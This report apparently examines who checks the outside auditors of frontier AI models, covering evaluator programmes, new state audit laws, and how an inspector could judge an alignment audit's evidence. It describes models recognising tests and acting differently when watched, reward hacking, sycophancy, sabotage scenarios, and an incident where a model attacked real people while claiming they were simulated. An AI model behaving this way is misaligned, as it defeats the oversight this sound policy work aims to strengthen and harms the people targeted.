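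Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, study a narrow question and need approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had opposed such ties in an open letter. Congress restricted consulting by auditors in 2002 out of similar concern about their business ties.

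Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the METR team's work. This isolation protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who could spot a mistake.

OpenAI's programme, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, is narrower. It has four assessors.

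| Assessor | What it will study | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed |
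| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme because it is voluntary, but notes that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Under the terms it quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms protect OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims, while a reported refusal still lets careful readers see that something may be missing.

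Time also limits what evaluators can do with their access. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. An outsider would need to see that output, and how the team checked it, to judge how far to trust the findings.

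### Has anyone inspected an outside alignment auditor?

As of November 2026, nobody appears to inspect the outside reviewers of frontier AI models, although the evidence is indirect. In January, Brundage and colleagues were still asking policymakers to create a body to oversee AI auditors. In September, NPR found that evaluators had no uniform rules, so an inspector would have had no agreed standard to hold them to. In METR's accounts of its three reviews, the only outside party described as checking its text before publication is Anthropic, the company under review. Anthropic was mainly looking for confidential information, not for mistakes in METR's reasoning.

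A few arrangements come close to inspecting an outside auditor's work. Anthropic's internal team reviewed the same 2025 report as METR, so a comparison could show what each had missed. But METR saw a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, so the two were not independent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week examination of the scope and quality of a set of alignment tests, but those tests belong to OpenAI, not to an outside auditor.

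Someone may have examined an evaluator's work in private. A developer could demand such a review before sharing a model, and the public might not know because most contracts between developers and evaluators are confidential.

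## Laws and proposals for overseeing AI auditors

California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 about the auditors of AI models. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California does not, but it will keep a register of auditors and give a state designation to the ones it considers expert. Neither state has arranged for anyone to regularly review the files from a sample of finished audits, which is the core of the PCAOB's work.

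### California's verification organisations

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework. By the start of 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how an AI auditor can become an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a title for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models.

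The version of SB 813 that an Assembly committee considered in July would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards for AI audits, one for minimum legal compliance and one for best practice. Legislators removed the commission before they passed the bill. Under the final text, the agency only has to identify existing standards and consider them when it decides who qualifies. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* still says the law creates the commission, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the final text underneath a summary of the old version.

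An applicant for the title must describe its staff's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

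The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take into account failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Most of these would be familiar to a PCAOB inspector. But inspectors find poor documentation by reading files, and SB 813 doesn't set a schedule for the agency to read an IVO's files or expressly give it the right to demand them.

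Instead, each IVO reports once a year to the agency and the legislature. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes in its governance, its funding or the details in its application. The report does not have to mention any audits, so an IVO could approve every model it examined on almost no evidence and still file a complete report.

The California agency could partly fix this itself by making consent to hand over files a condition of becoming an IVO. The PCAOB can demand files because firms give similar consent when they register. The agency has a reason to do this, because the law requires it to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable.

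No developer has to hire an IVO, and an auditor that loses the title can go on auditing. Losing it would therefore hurt an auditor about as much as expulsion from the SEC Practice Section hurt an accounting firm before 2002. The law does give developers one reason to want an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI model, the developer's having had an audit under one of the identified standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This could create demand for lenient auditors as well as good ones.

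### A registry that acts on complaints

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering.

A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a company follows its published safety framework would probably count, since California law requires large developers to have one. An examination of whether a model is hiding its goals might not, unless someone commissions it to assess compliance. METR's reviews of Anthropic would be a borderline case.

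The law also regulates independent AI audits, though California had not enacted a requirement for them as of July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators wrote such requirements into several earlier bills, including the one that became the state's frontier AI law, but later removed them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she expects the new framework to be a first step towards more required audits.

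AB 1405 sets stricter rules than SB 813 for how auditors work. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, three years longer than the PCAOB requires. Their reports must state what they did not assess and where they lacked access. They may not audit systems they helped to design, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the client in the work being audited.

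The files will therefore exist, but the agency has no duty to look at them. After receiving a report of misconduct, it may investigate an auditor and obtain the information it needs. A developer that has received a clean audit is unlikely to complain about it. Outsiders may never see the audit, because the law doesn't require the auditor to give it to anyone but the client. The most useful complaints would come from the auditor's employees, and the law forbids auditors from silencing or punishing them. An employee's internal report exposed KPMG's use of the leaked inspection lists, but only after nearly two years.

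If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation. It can also refer the case to the state attorney general, but it cannot impose fines itself.

Licensed accountants satisfy most of the rules on independence and reporting by following their own professional standards, and the agency passes complaints about them to the state's Board of Accountancy. The profession's peer review also covers work under the AICPA's attestation standards, so a reviewer might read an accounting firm's AI audit as part of a regular sample, whereas a nonprofit such as METR would face no routine review. But peer reviewers miss a lot, as the AICPA's own re-checks show, and few are likely to know much about AI.

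The law also became weaker in places as it went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final one bars them only during the audit. The PCAOB adopted a one-year ban for its senior staff after the KPMG leak. As introduced, the bill required auditors to publish procedures detailed enough for an outsider to judge them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). They now have to list the standards they use and the basis for any claims of accuracy. The 2025 version also expressly let auditors show confidential client information to organisations that conduct quality control peer review. The final text has no such provision, so an auditor's contract with the developer may determine whether a reviewer can see the file.

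### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois went further than any other state by requiring the audit itself. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the act, which preceded the final one, defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. That version requires each such developer to hire an independent third party for an audit every year from 1 January 2028.

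The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the Act that requires it to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Alignment is covered indirectly, because the framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. An auditor would have to check that the company had assessed that risk as promised, but could do so without testing any model.

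The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are a rulebook maintained by the AICPA. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so the auditor will have to choose a standard, and the developer can choose an auditor whose standard it likes. The Act also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It is unclear whether that would rule out a firm like Accenture, which has business ties to Anthropic.

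The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. But the developer can forbid the auditor to copy or remove material, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on site. These are sensible precautions for companies with valuable secrets, though they could leave the auditor with very few records for anyone who later wants to check the audit.

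The audit report must describe the auditor's method, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Readers learn more from this than from a financial audit report. The engrossed bill also exempts an auditor's work papers from freedom of information requests if the state obtains them, so its drafters evidently thought the state might do so. But the audit provision does not assign anyone to license the auditors or read their files.

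According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is 0.6 percent of annual revenue.

The state timetables are poorly coordinated. The first Illinois audits can begin on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, a year before California's registry has to open. Auditors who register in California are also asked which Californian laws they audit under, so an auditor who examines a San Francisco company only under Illinois law probably won't need to register.

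### The White House accord and a federal draft

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and each company hires its own auditor. Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee the accord, but checking that companies hire auditors is different from checking whether the auditors do good work.

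The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would create oversight closer to the PCAOB's. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, set their standards of practice, review their audit results, and suspend or discipline those that broke the rules.

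The PCAOB has all the powers in the table below, and it can also fine auditors.

| Power over auditors | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Illinois audit provision | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or register them | Optional title | Compulsory from 2029 | None | Licence |
| Set rules for their work | Criteria for the title | Some in the law, and the agency may add more | General wording only | Standards of practice |
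| Read a regular sample of audit files | None | None | None | Reviews audit results |
| Investigate them | Procedures due by 2028 | After a complaint | None | Not described |
| Withdraw approval | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |

Reviewing results is less thorough than inspection, because a federal centre that received only the IVOs' conclusions would know no more than an investor reading a clean audit opinion. The draft requires developers to give IVOs access to unredacted records, and Congress could add a similar right for the centre to see the IVOs' records.

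### A PCAOB for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the audit standards, much as the SEC approves the PCAOB's. The nonprofit would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A second auditor would repeat some audits, and the rate at which auditors agreed would serve as a measure of quality. The paper also calls for safeguards against capture, in which the overseer ends up serving the companies or auditors it oversees.

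Accreditation constrains auditors only if they need it to do audits. The proposal would therefore also need a law like Illinois's, so that developers had to be audited and only accredited auditors could audit them. California and Illinois have each enacted part of this arrangement.

Re-performance is the most ambitious element. The AICPA's specialists only re-read files, but a second auditor who tests the same model could find things that are not in the file. The second auditor would have to work without seeing the first one's work, unlike METR, which saw Anthropic's internal review in 2025.

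Agreement between auditors is a poor measure of quality by itself, because bad auditors can agree with each other very often. In the AuditBench experiment, the AI investigator named a model's planted behaviour in 58 percent of runs with the best tool and in 22.3 percent with a technique that backfired. Suppose two auditors examine the same model independently and both have the better success rate. They agree if both find the behaviour or both miss it:

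0.58² + 0.42² = 0.51

Two auditors with the worse technique would agree more often:

0.223² + 0.777² = 0.65

The weaker pair reaches the same answer 65 percent of the time, mostly because both usually find nothing. An overseer who ranked auditors by agreement would therefore prefer the weaker pair. Real auditors who share tools and training would agree even more often than calculated here, because the calculation assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. Disagreement is more informative, because if one auditor finds a real problem that another missed, the overseer learns something about the second auditor that the report would not have shown.

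Capture of an overseer would be harder to prevent than in accounting. The PCAOB's levy falls on thousands of companies, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so each would pay a large share of a similar levy. Most people who understand alignment audits work for a developer or an evaluator, or hope to. A compulsory levy would at least prevent a developer from withholding money after a bad report. A ban on moving straight from the overseer to a developer would address the loophole that KPMG exploited when it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB.

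### Government auditors and voluntary standards

Alternatively, a public body could do some of the audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide who should audit advanced AI. It recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical examinations of models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could do the rest, including audits of company governance and security and tests that use a model only from the outside. The paper suggests that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety.

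Government auditors don't risk losing a client's fee, and a law can give them access that a private evaluator has to negotiate. Companies may also be more willing to show secrets to a government body than to a firm that works for their rivals. But a government that wants its own country's developers to win may not welcome bad news about their models. It would also have to match the pay of companies competing for the same people.

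A public auditor can make mistakes too, so someone still has to check its work. Under the Government Accountability Office's standards, American government audit offices must have an outside peer review at least every three years. A public AI auditor could also be peer reviewed, perhaps by a similar body from another country. This would take less work than creating a new regulator, though the two bodies might be too lenient with each other.

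Evaluators could instead agree on their own rules, as they did in the voluntary standard AEF-1. They can revise such a standard quickly when testing methods change, and a new evaluator can use it to resist a developer that wants to control the results. But an evaluator can claim to follow the standard without anyone checking, and could break it as Andersen broke its professional standards.

Voluntary standards may still gain legal weight. SB 813 directs the agency to consider standards developed by AI auditors, among others, and Illinois requires audits to follow "best practices" without defining them. Unless someone writes a better standard, an auditor or court interpreting that phrase may well turn to a document like AEF-1.

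### Is it too early, too expensive or too political?

Business groups argue that there is not yet a profession to regulate. The Business Software Alliance wrote in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups later called the field "virtually non-existent" in their letter opposing AB 1405.

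Rules written now could require methods that don't work, and auditors would have to use them anyway. Anthropic argued in 2024 that it was not yet obvious what standards AI systems should have to meet, and that the way to find out was to build prototypes. By June 2026, however, its chief executive wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with the government able to block a release. Anthropic's policy framework also suggested licensing evaluators and funding them with government or pooled money, so that they would not depend on any one developer.

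The trade groups' letter also undermines its own conclusion. The groups wrote that auditors should face consequences for misconduct and work to clear standards, and a second-tier body would provide both. The committee staff who quoted the letter concluded that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits. Waiting for the profession to mature before overseeing it would repeat the history of accounting, where effective oversight came after Enron. But the objection is a good reason for an overseer to start by reading files and publishing its findings, and to write detailed rules about method later.

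The complaint about cost is stronger for ordinary businesses than for frontier developers. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites a Government Operations Agency estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost the agency $5 million to $10 million a year. If six frontier developers split the higher figure, each would pay about $1.7 million a year, a trivial amount for companies of their size.

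Under AB 1405, however, the auditors pay through annual registration fees, which the agency must set no higher than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would owe between $250,000 and $500,000 a year. A large consulting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit that takes no money from developers might have to give up covered audits. The state can avoid this by subsidising the registry or by charging the developers instead.

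The California Chamber thought that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for every use of AI, and that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would go through the state's usual rule-making process. Encode, an AI advocacy group, wanted the legislature to choose a meaningful share of the members, because the governor would have appointed five of the seven. The bill's author agreed to let the speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one each.

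The legislature then dropped the commission and gave the job to an agency whose head the governor appoints. This probably made the Chamber happier, since the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. It made Encode's concern more serious, because one elected official now controls the whole process. One elected official would also control a federal centre inside the executive branch, and a nonprofit would not necessarily be free of political control. The PCAOB is a private corporation, but the SEC has still replaced most of its board twice since 2017.

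## Inspecting an alignment audit: what carries over from accounting

PCAOB inspectors faulted EY's audit of Issuer C for too little evidence without knowing whether the company's accounts were wrong. An inspector could likewise check whether an alignment audit's tests support a report that a model has no hidden goals. Whether this would work depends on six conditions that accounting inspections relied on.

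| Condition | PCAOB inspection | AICPA peer review | FRC inspection | Alignment audits now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard | The PCAOB's own standards | The AICPA's standards | British standards | None widely accepted |
| A full record | Rules on work papers | The firm's files | Similar rules, though KPMG staff forged papers | Software can log every test |
| Enough audits to sample | 780 audits in 2025 | About 6,700 reviews a year | 116 audits in 2025/26 | A handful a year |
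| Independent inspectors | Full-time staff, some of whom later join the firms | The firm picks and pays its reviewer | The regulator's staff | No inspectors |
| Sanctions | Fines, bans and loss of registration | Training, and rarely expulsion | Fines and exclusion, through a tribunal | Almost none |
| Later events that expose bad audits | Restatements and bankruptcies | Malpractice claims | Carillion's collapse | Incidents that are hard to interpret |

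### Testing the conditions on alignment audits

The most obvious gap is the lack of a standard. Brundage and colleagues found no criteria for auditing frontier AI that were both widely accepted and detailed enough to use. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which proposes disclosure rules for a major machine-learning conference, likewise notes that outside audits vary in scope, access and reporting. An inspector therefore has no rule to cite when an auditor runs too few tests, but can still compare the work with the auditor's claims and the plan it wrote beforehand. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, so an auditor that dropped a planned test would have to explain why.

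Alignment auditors could keep better records than accountants do. Software can save and timestamp every message between the tester and the model as the test runs. That would make it harder to invent records, as staff at BF Borgers did. A dishonest auditor could still have a model write 300 fake transcripts in minutes, but an inspector with access to the developer's server logs could catch the fraud because the logs would contain no matching requests.

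There are too few alignment audits to say much about an auditor from a sample. METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. Suppose an inspector reads six alignment audits in a year and finds none deficient. The usual way to express what remains possible is to find the deficiency rate, p, at which six clean results in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

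(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

A deficiency rate of up to about 39 percent is therefore still possible, which is as bad as the 2015 figure for pension plan audits. The inspector would need 29 clean audits in a row to bring the limit below 10 percent. This calculation treats the six audits as a sample of how these auditors generally work. If the inspector picked them at random from only 12 audits done that year, the limit is tighter, and at most three of those 12 were bad. An inspector who read all 12 would not need to estimate that number, and would have no selection list that could leak, as happened with KPMG.

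Independent inspectors would be hard to find in such a small field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has the expertise and doesn't need to win clients, but it carries out alignment audits itself, so someone else would have to inspect those. An inspector would also have few sanctions at first, mainly publishing its findings, because the new state laws allow little beyond taking away a title or a registration.

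Later events are a weaker check on alignment audits than on accounting audits. UK AISI (2026) investigated a July 2026 incident in which the Anthropic model Mythos 5, during a hacking evaluation, tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. The targets were real people with no connection to the test, but the model wrongly stated that they were simulated and part of the evaluation. Such an incident shows that the model did something bad, but not that an earlier audit was bad. A restatement corrects the same accounts that the auditor signed off on, whereas an incident may involve a newer version of the model or a situation that no auditor claimed to have tested. And a model that quietly did poor safety research might never cause an incident.

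Inspectors can't plant a fraud in a listed company to test its auditor, but they could send an AI auditor a model with a planted behaviour, like those that Sheshadri and colleagues made, without saying what the behaviour was, or mix it with unaltered models. METR's objection that planted flaws are easier to find than real ones still applies, so a good score would be weak evidence that the auditor can find real flaws, though a bad score would be informative.

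### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the conclusion of a complete and honest audit file can still be wrong. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. The study gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so the problem is probably growing.

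These scores measure an ability that the researchers drew out by choosing the questions that worked best for each model. A model that can spot a test when asked may never think about it during a task. Li and colleagues did not study whether models act on what they notice, but they cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. This suggests that at least some models act on test awareness.

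In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Four models acted as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5 percent of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 36.3 percent when it reasoned first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. When asked directly, Opus was no worse than Sonnet at telling evaluations from real use, and slightly better in some settings, so it may have noticed tests just as often but mentioned them less.

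More realistic tests solve only part of the problem. AISI's team copied the coding tool Claude Code so closely that, on ordinary tasks, the best model told the copy from real use only 62 percent of the time. The models still picked out the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was more sensitive than anything in the real transcripts. The team points out that a model given such work in real life would be just as suspicious, so the tests would still predict its behaviour. This holds only if auditors can guess which sensitive jobs the model will really get. The Mythos 5 incident also shows that a model can mistake a real situation for a test, so an auditor cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was at stake.

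### Do different auditors reach the same verdict?

In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues had two AI models audit the same targets. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario, the target responds, and other models grade the result. Each pair of auditor and target ran 20 times, and a panel of three models scored the results from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. "Reward hacking" here means cheating on impossible coding tasks, and "sycophancy" means supporting a bad code change because the user insists.

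| Behaviour and target | Audited by GPT-5.6 Sol | Audited by Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking, Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy, Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported that the two targets hardly ever cheat, while Grok 4.5 would have reported a real problem. But the auditors agreed that DeepSeek was the more sycophantic target.

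Small changes in the set-up moved the scores even more. When the researchers gave the Grok auditor a real codebase, Grok's reward-hacking score fell from 4.78 to 1.32. When they gave the auditors records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, together with the benchmark's abstract, the scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise came from the abstract alone, and the records had no such effect when the researchers described the behaviour in different words. Nobody knows which of these scores is closest to how the models behave in real use.

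Other studies have mixed results. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), which concerns prejudice rather than hidden goals, compared how eight audit tools ranked nine models. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, the tools scored 0.07, while random rankings averaged 0.12. With so few tools and models, the study could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found Petri much steadier. It compared small models with versions whose safety training had been removed. Petri's rating of "concerning" behaviour separated the two almost perfectly, and the choice of auditor and judge made little difference. This was an easy test because the models differed so much.

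In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, each with its own tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) published its own. Both companies thought well of OpenAI's o3 but disagreed more about o4-mini. In its summary, Anthropic described o4-mini as at least as aligned overall as its own models, while OpenAI found it weak on tests of scheming. Anthropic also reported that o4-mini was worse on many measures, which did not fully fit its summary. Anthropic's team warned that the absolute scores were "not meaningful", because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, but thought that clear differences between models were usually real.

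Auditors tend to agree when they compare models that differ a lot. But a report that a model has no hidden goals is an absolute claim about that model, and the answer can depend on the choice of auditor. An inspector should therefore not treat a second auditor's different result as proof that the first did poor work.

### An inspection of a clean report

Suppose an evaluator signs off in March on the finding that a developer's new model shows no sign of hidden goals and misbehaves in fewer than 1 percent of runs, and an inspector comes to review the audit in September. The evaluator ran 25 scenarios 12 times each, 300 runs in all. An AI judge flagged nine transcripts, and the evaluator's staff decided that all nine were false alarms.

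The evaluator is invented, but Souly and colleagues similarly found no confirmed sabotage by any of their four models. Their unusually open published account and the Slater study show why an inspector would want each of these records.

| Record | Why the inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | AISI told the model running its tests that its goal was to find misalignment. Dropping that line slightly raised refusals by one target and lowered them for another. |
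| Transcripts, including abandoned ones | The model running AISI's tests could rewind a conversation and try again if the target refused or grew suspicious. A file with only the final versions would hide this. |
| Model version and settings | AISI tested a pre-release Opus 4.5 but used the released version for one comparison, because the earlier one was not available. |
| Access limits | AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so its finding that GPT-5 never mentioned a test means little. |
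| Failed attempts | Safety filters stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from running some of Slater's audits. An auditor that left out such gaps would make its coverage look better than it was. |
| Grading | The inspector needs the judge's instructions, the flagged cases and the names of the people who read them. |

AISI's case study shows why the last row matters. Its text says that human reviewers found the flagged cases to be false alarms, but a figure caption says they read a subset. An inspector would ask how many they read and who chose them, and the answers may be satisfactory. The inspector would also ask whether anyone read transcripts that the judge had not flagged, since a judge can miss problems. As with financial work papers, the file should let an experienced outsider answer these questions without having to ask.

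The equivalent of a Part I.A deficiency would be a conclusion that the evaluator did not have enough evidence for when it signed. In the invented case, any of these would qualify:

- All 25 scenarios were about sabotaging research, yet the report says the model has no hidden goals of any kind. AISI avoided this mistake by limiting its conclusion and listing what it had not tested.
- Staff read three of the nine flagged transcripts and dismissed all nine.
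- The model said that it suspected a test in a third of the runs, and the evaluator counted those runs as clean without comment.
- The evaluator took the developer's word about how it had trained the model and presented it as a finding. METR published its assumptions as assumptions.
- The developer released a different version from the one tested, and the evaluator did nothing to check that the two behave alike.

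An unlabelled prompt file would be a lesser fault, like those listed in Part I.B of a PCAOB inspection report. Missing a hidden goal would not be a deficiency if the evaluator did everything its claim required, just as an auditor is not at fault when an honest random sample of invoices misses every fake.

### What 300 clean runs can support

The inspector can check the evaluator's 1 percent claim with a calculator. The method is the same as for the six audits:

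(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If the 300 runs were independent and none showed bad behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. Such a result would barely support the evaluator's claim of fewer than 1 percent.

But the evaluator used only 25 scenarios, running each one 12 times. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) dealt with the same problem when it re-ran tests on code written by AI models. In one group, all 59 pieces of code that had passed before passed again. If the 59 were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 4.95 percent, but they came from only 25 tasks, and counting each task once raised the limit to 11.29 percent. If the evaluator's model responds to a scenario in much the same way all 12 times, its 300 runs provide little more evidence than 25 independent runs would, and the limit is also about 11 percent.

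Two other weaknesses raise the limit. If the judge notices only half of the bad runs, the limit rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. If the model mentions a test as often as Sonnet 4.5 did when reasoning, and the evaluator sets those runs aside, 191 runs remain and the limit is 1.6 percent. No correction can account for a model that recognises the tests without mentioning them. All these limits apply only to situations like the 25 the evaluator thought of.

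The inspector would therefore report a Part I.A-style deficiency because the evidence does not support "fewer than 1 percent", even though the model may well be fine.

### Repeating the audit after the model has changed

By September the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model, but the inspector can still regrade the saved transcripts. Reading all 300 at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, or about two working weeks. Reading a random 60 of the unflagged ones would be quicker, but even if all 60 were clean, up to about 5 percent of the rest could still be bad, which is too many to support a 1 percent claim. Some disagreement with the original grades would be normal. The three judges in the Slater study agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

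Running the tests again is harder. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and let the inspector use it. An automated audit also depends on the models that ran and judged the tests, which their makers may have retired. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework, as of December 2025, contained no explicit commitment to have outsiders replicate its evaluations. A developer could agree in its contract with the auditor to keep audited versions for a few years.

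Even with the same models, answers would differ from run to run, so the inspector would have to compare rates. Suppose the evaluator's 300 runs included no bad ones and the inspector's 300 new runs included four. If the true rate had not changed, all four would fall in the inspector's set about one time in 16, so this would be weak evidence that the evaluator had done anything wrong. But the four transcripts would show directly that the model had a problem, and the developer would want to know.

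Testing the model's successor would reveal very little about the March audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. As in accounting, a late inspection is mainly useful for judging the auditor.

### Is it worth inspecting alignment auditors yet?

In the invented case, the inspector compared the scope of the claim with the scope of the tests, checked who had read the flagged transcripts and redid the arithmetic. Almost nothing the inspector did required knowing the model's actual goals, which is the best argument for starting inspections now. However, such inspections would rarely fault an auditor that claims very little. The inspector could counter that by publishing what each audit covered as well as whether the evidence supported its claims.

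Sceptics can reply that without a settled method, an inspector would just impose personal preferences. The Slater results support this objection. An inspector who insisted on realistic codebases would have pushed auditors towards a set-up that found much less cheating, and nobody could say whether this made the audits better or worse. For now, inspectors should leave the choice of tests to the auditors and judge only whether the tests support the claim. The drawback is that inspections would not assess the quality of the tests, which is what the public most needs to know about.

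Experts are also scarce, and each one who becomes an inspector is one fewer auditor. But redoing the arithmetic and tracing the flagged cases takes statistical skill and patience more than rare knowledge of AI. If a team spent a week on each audit, as PCAOB teams do on average, six audits would take six weeks. A greater danger is that auditors will talk less knowledgeable inspectors out of their findings.

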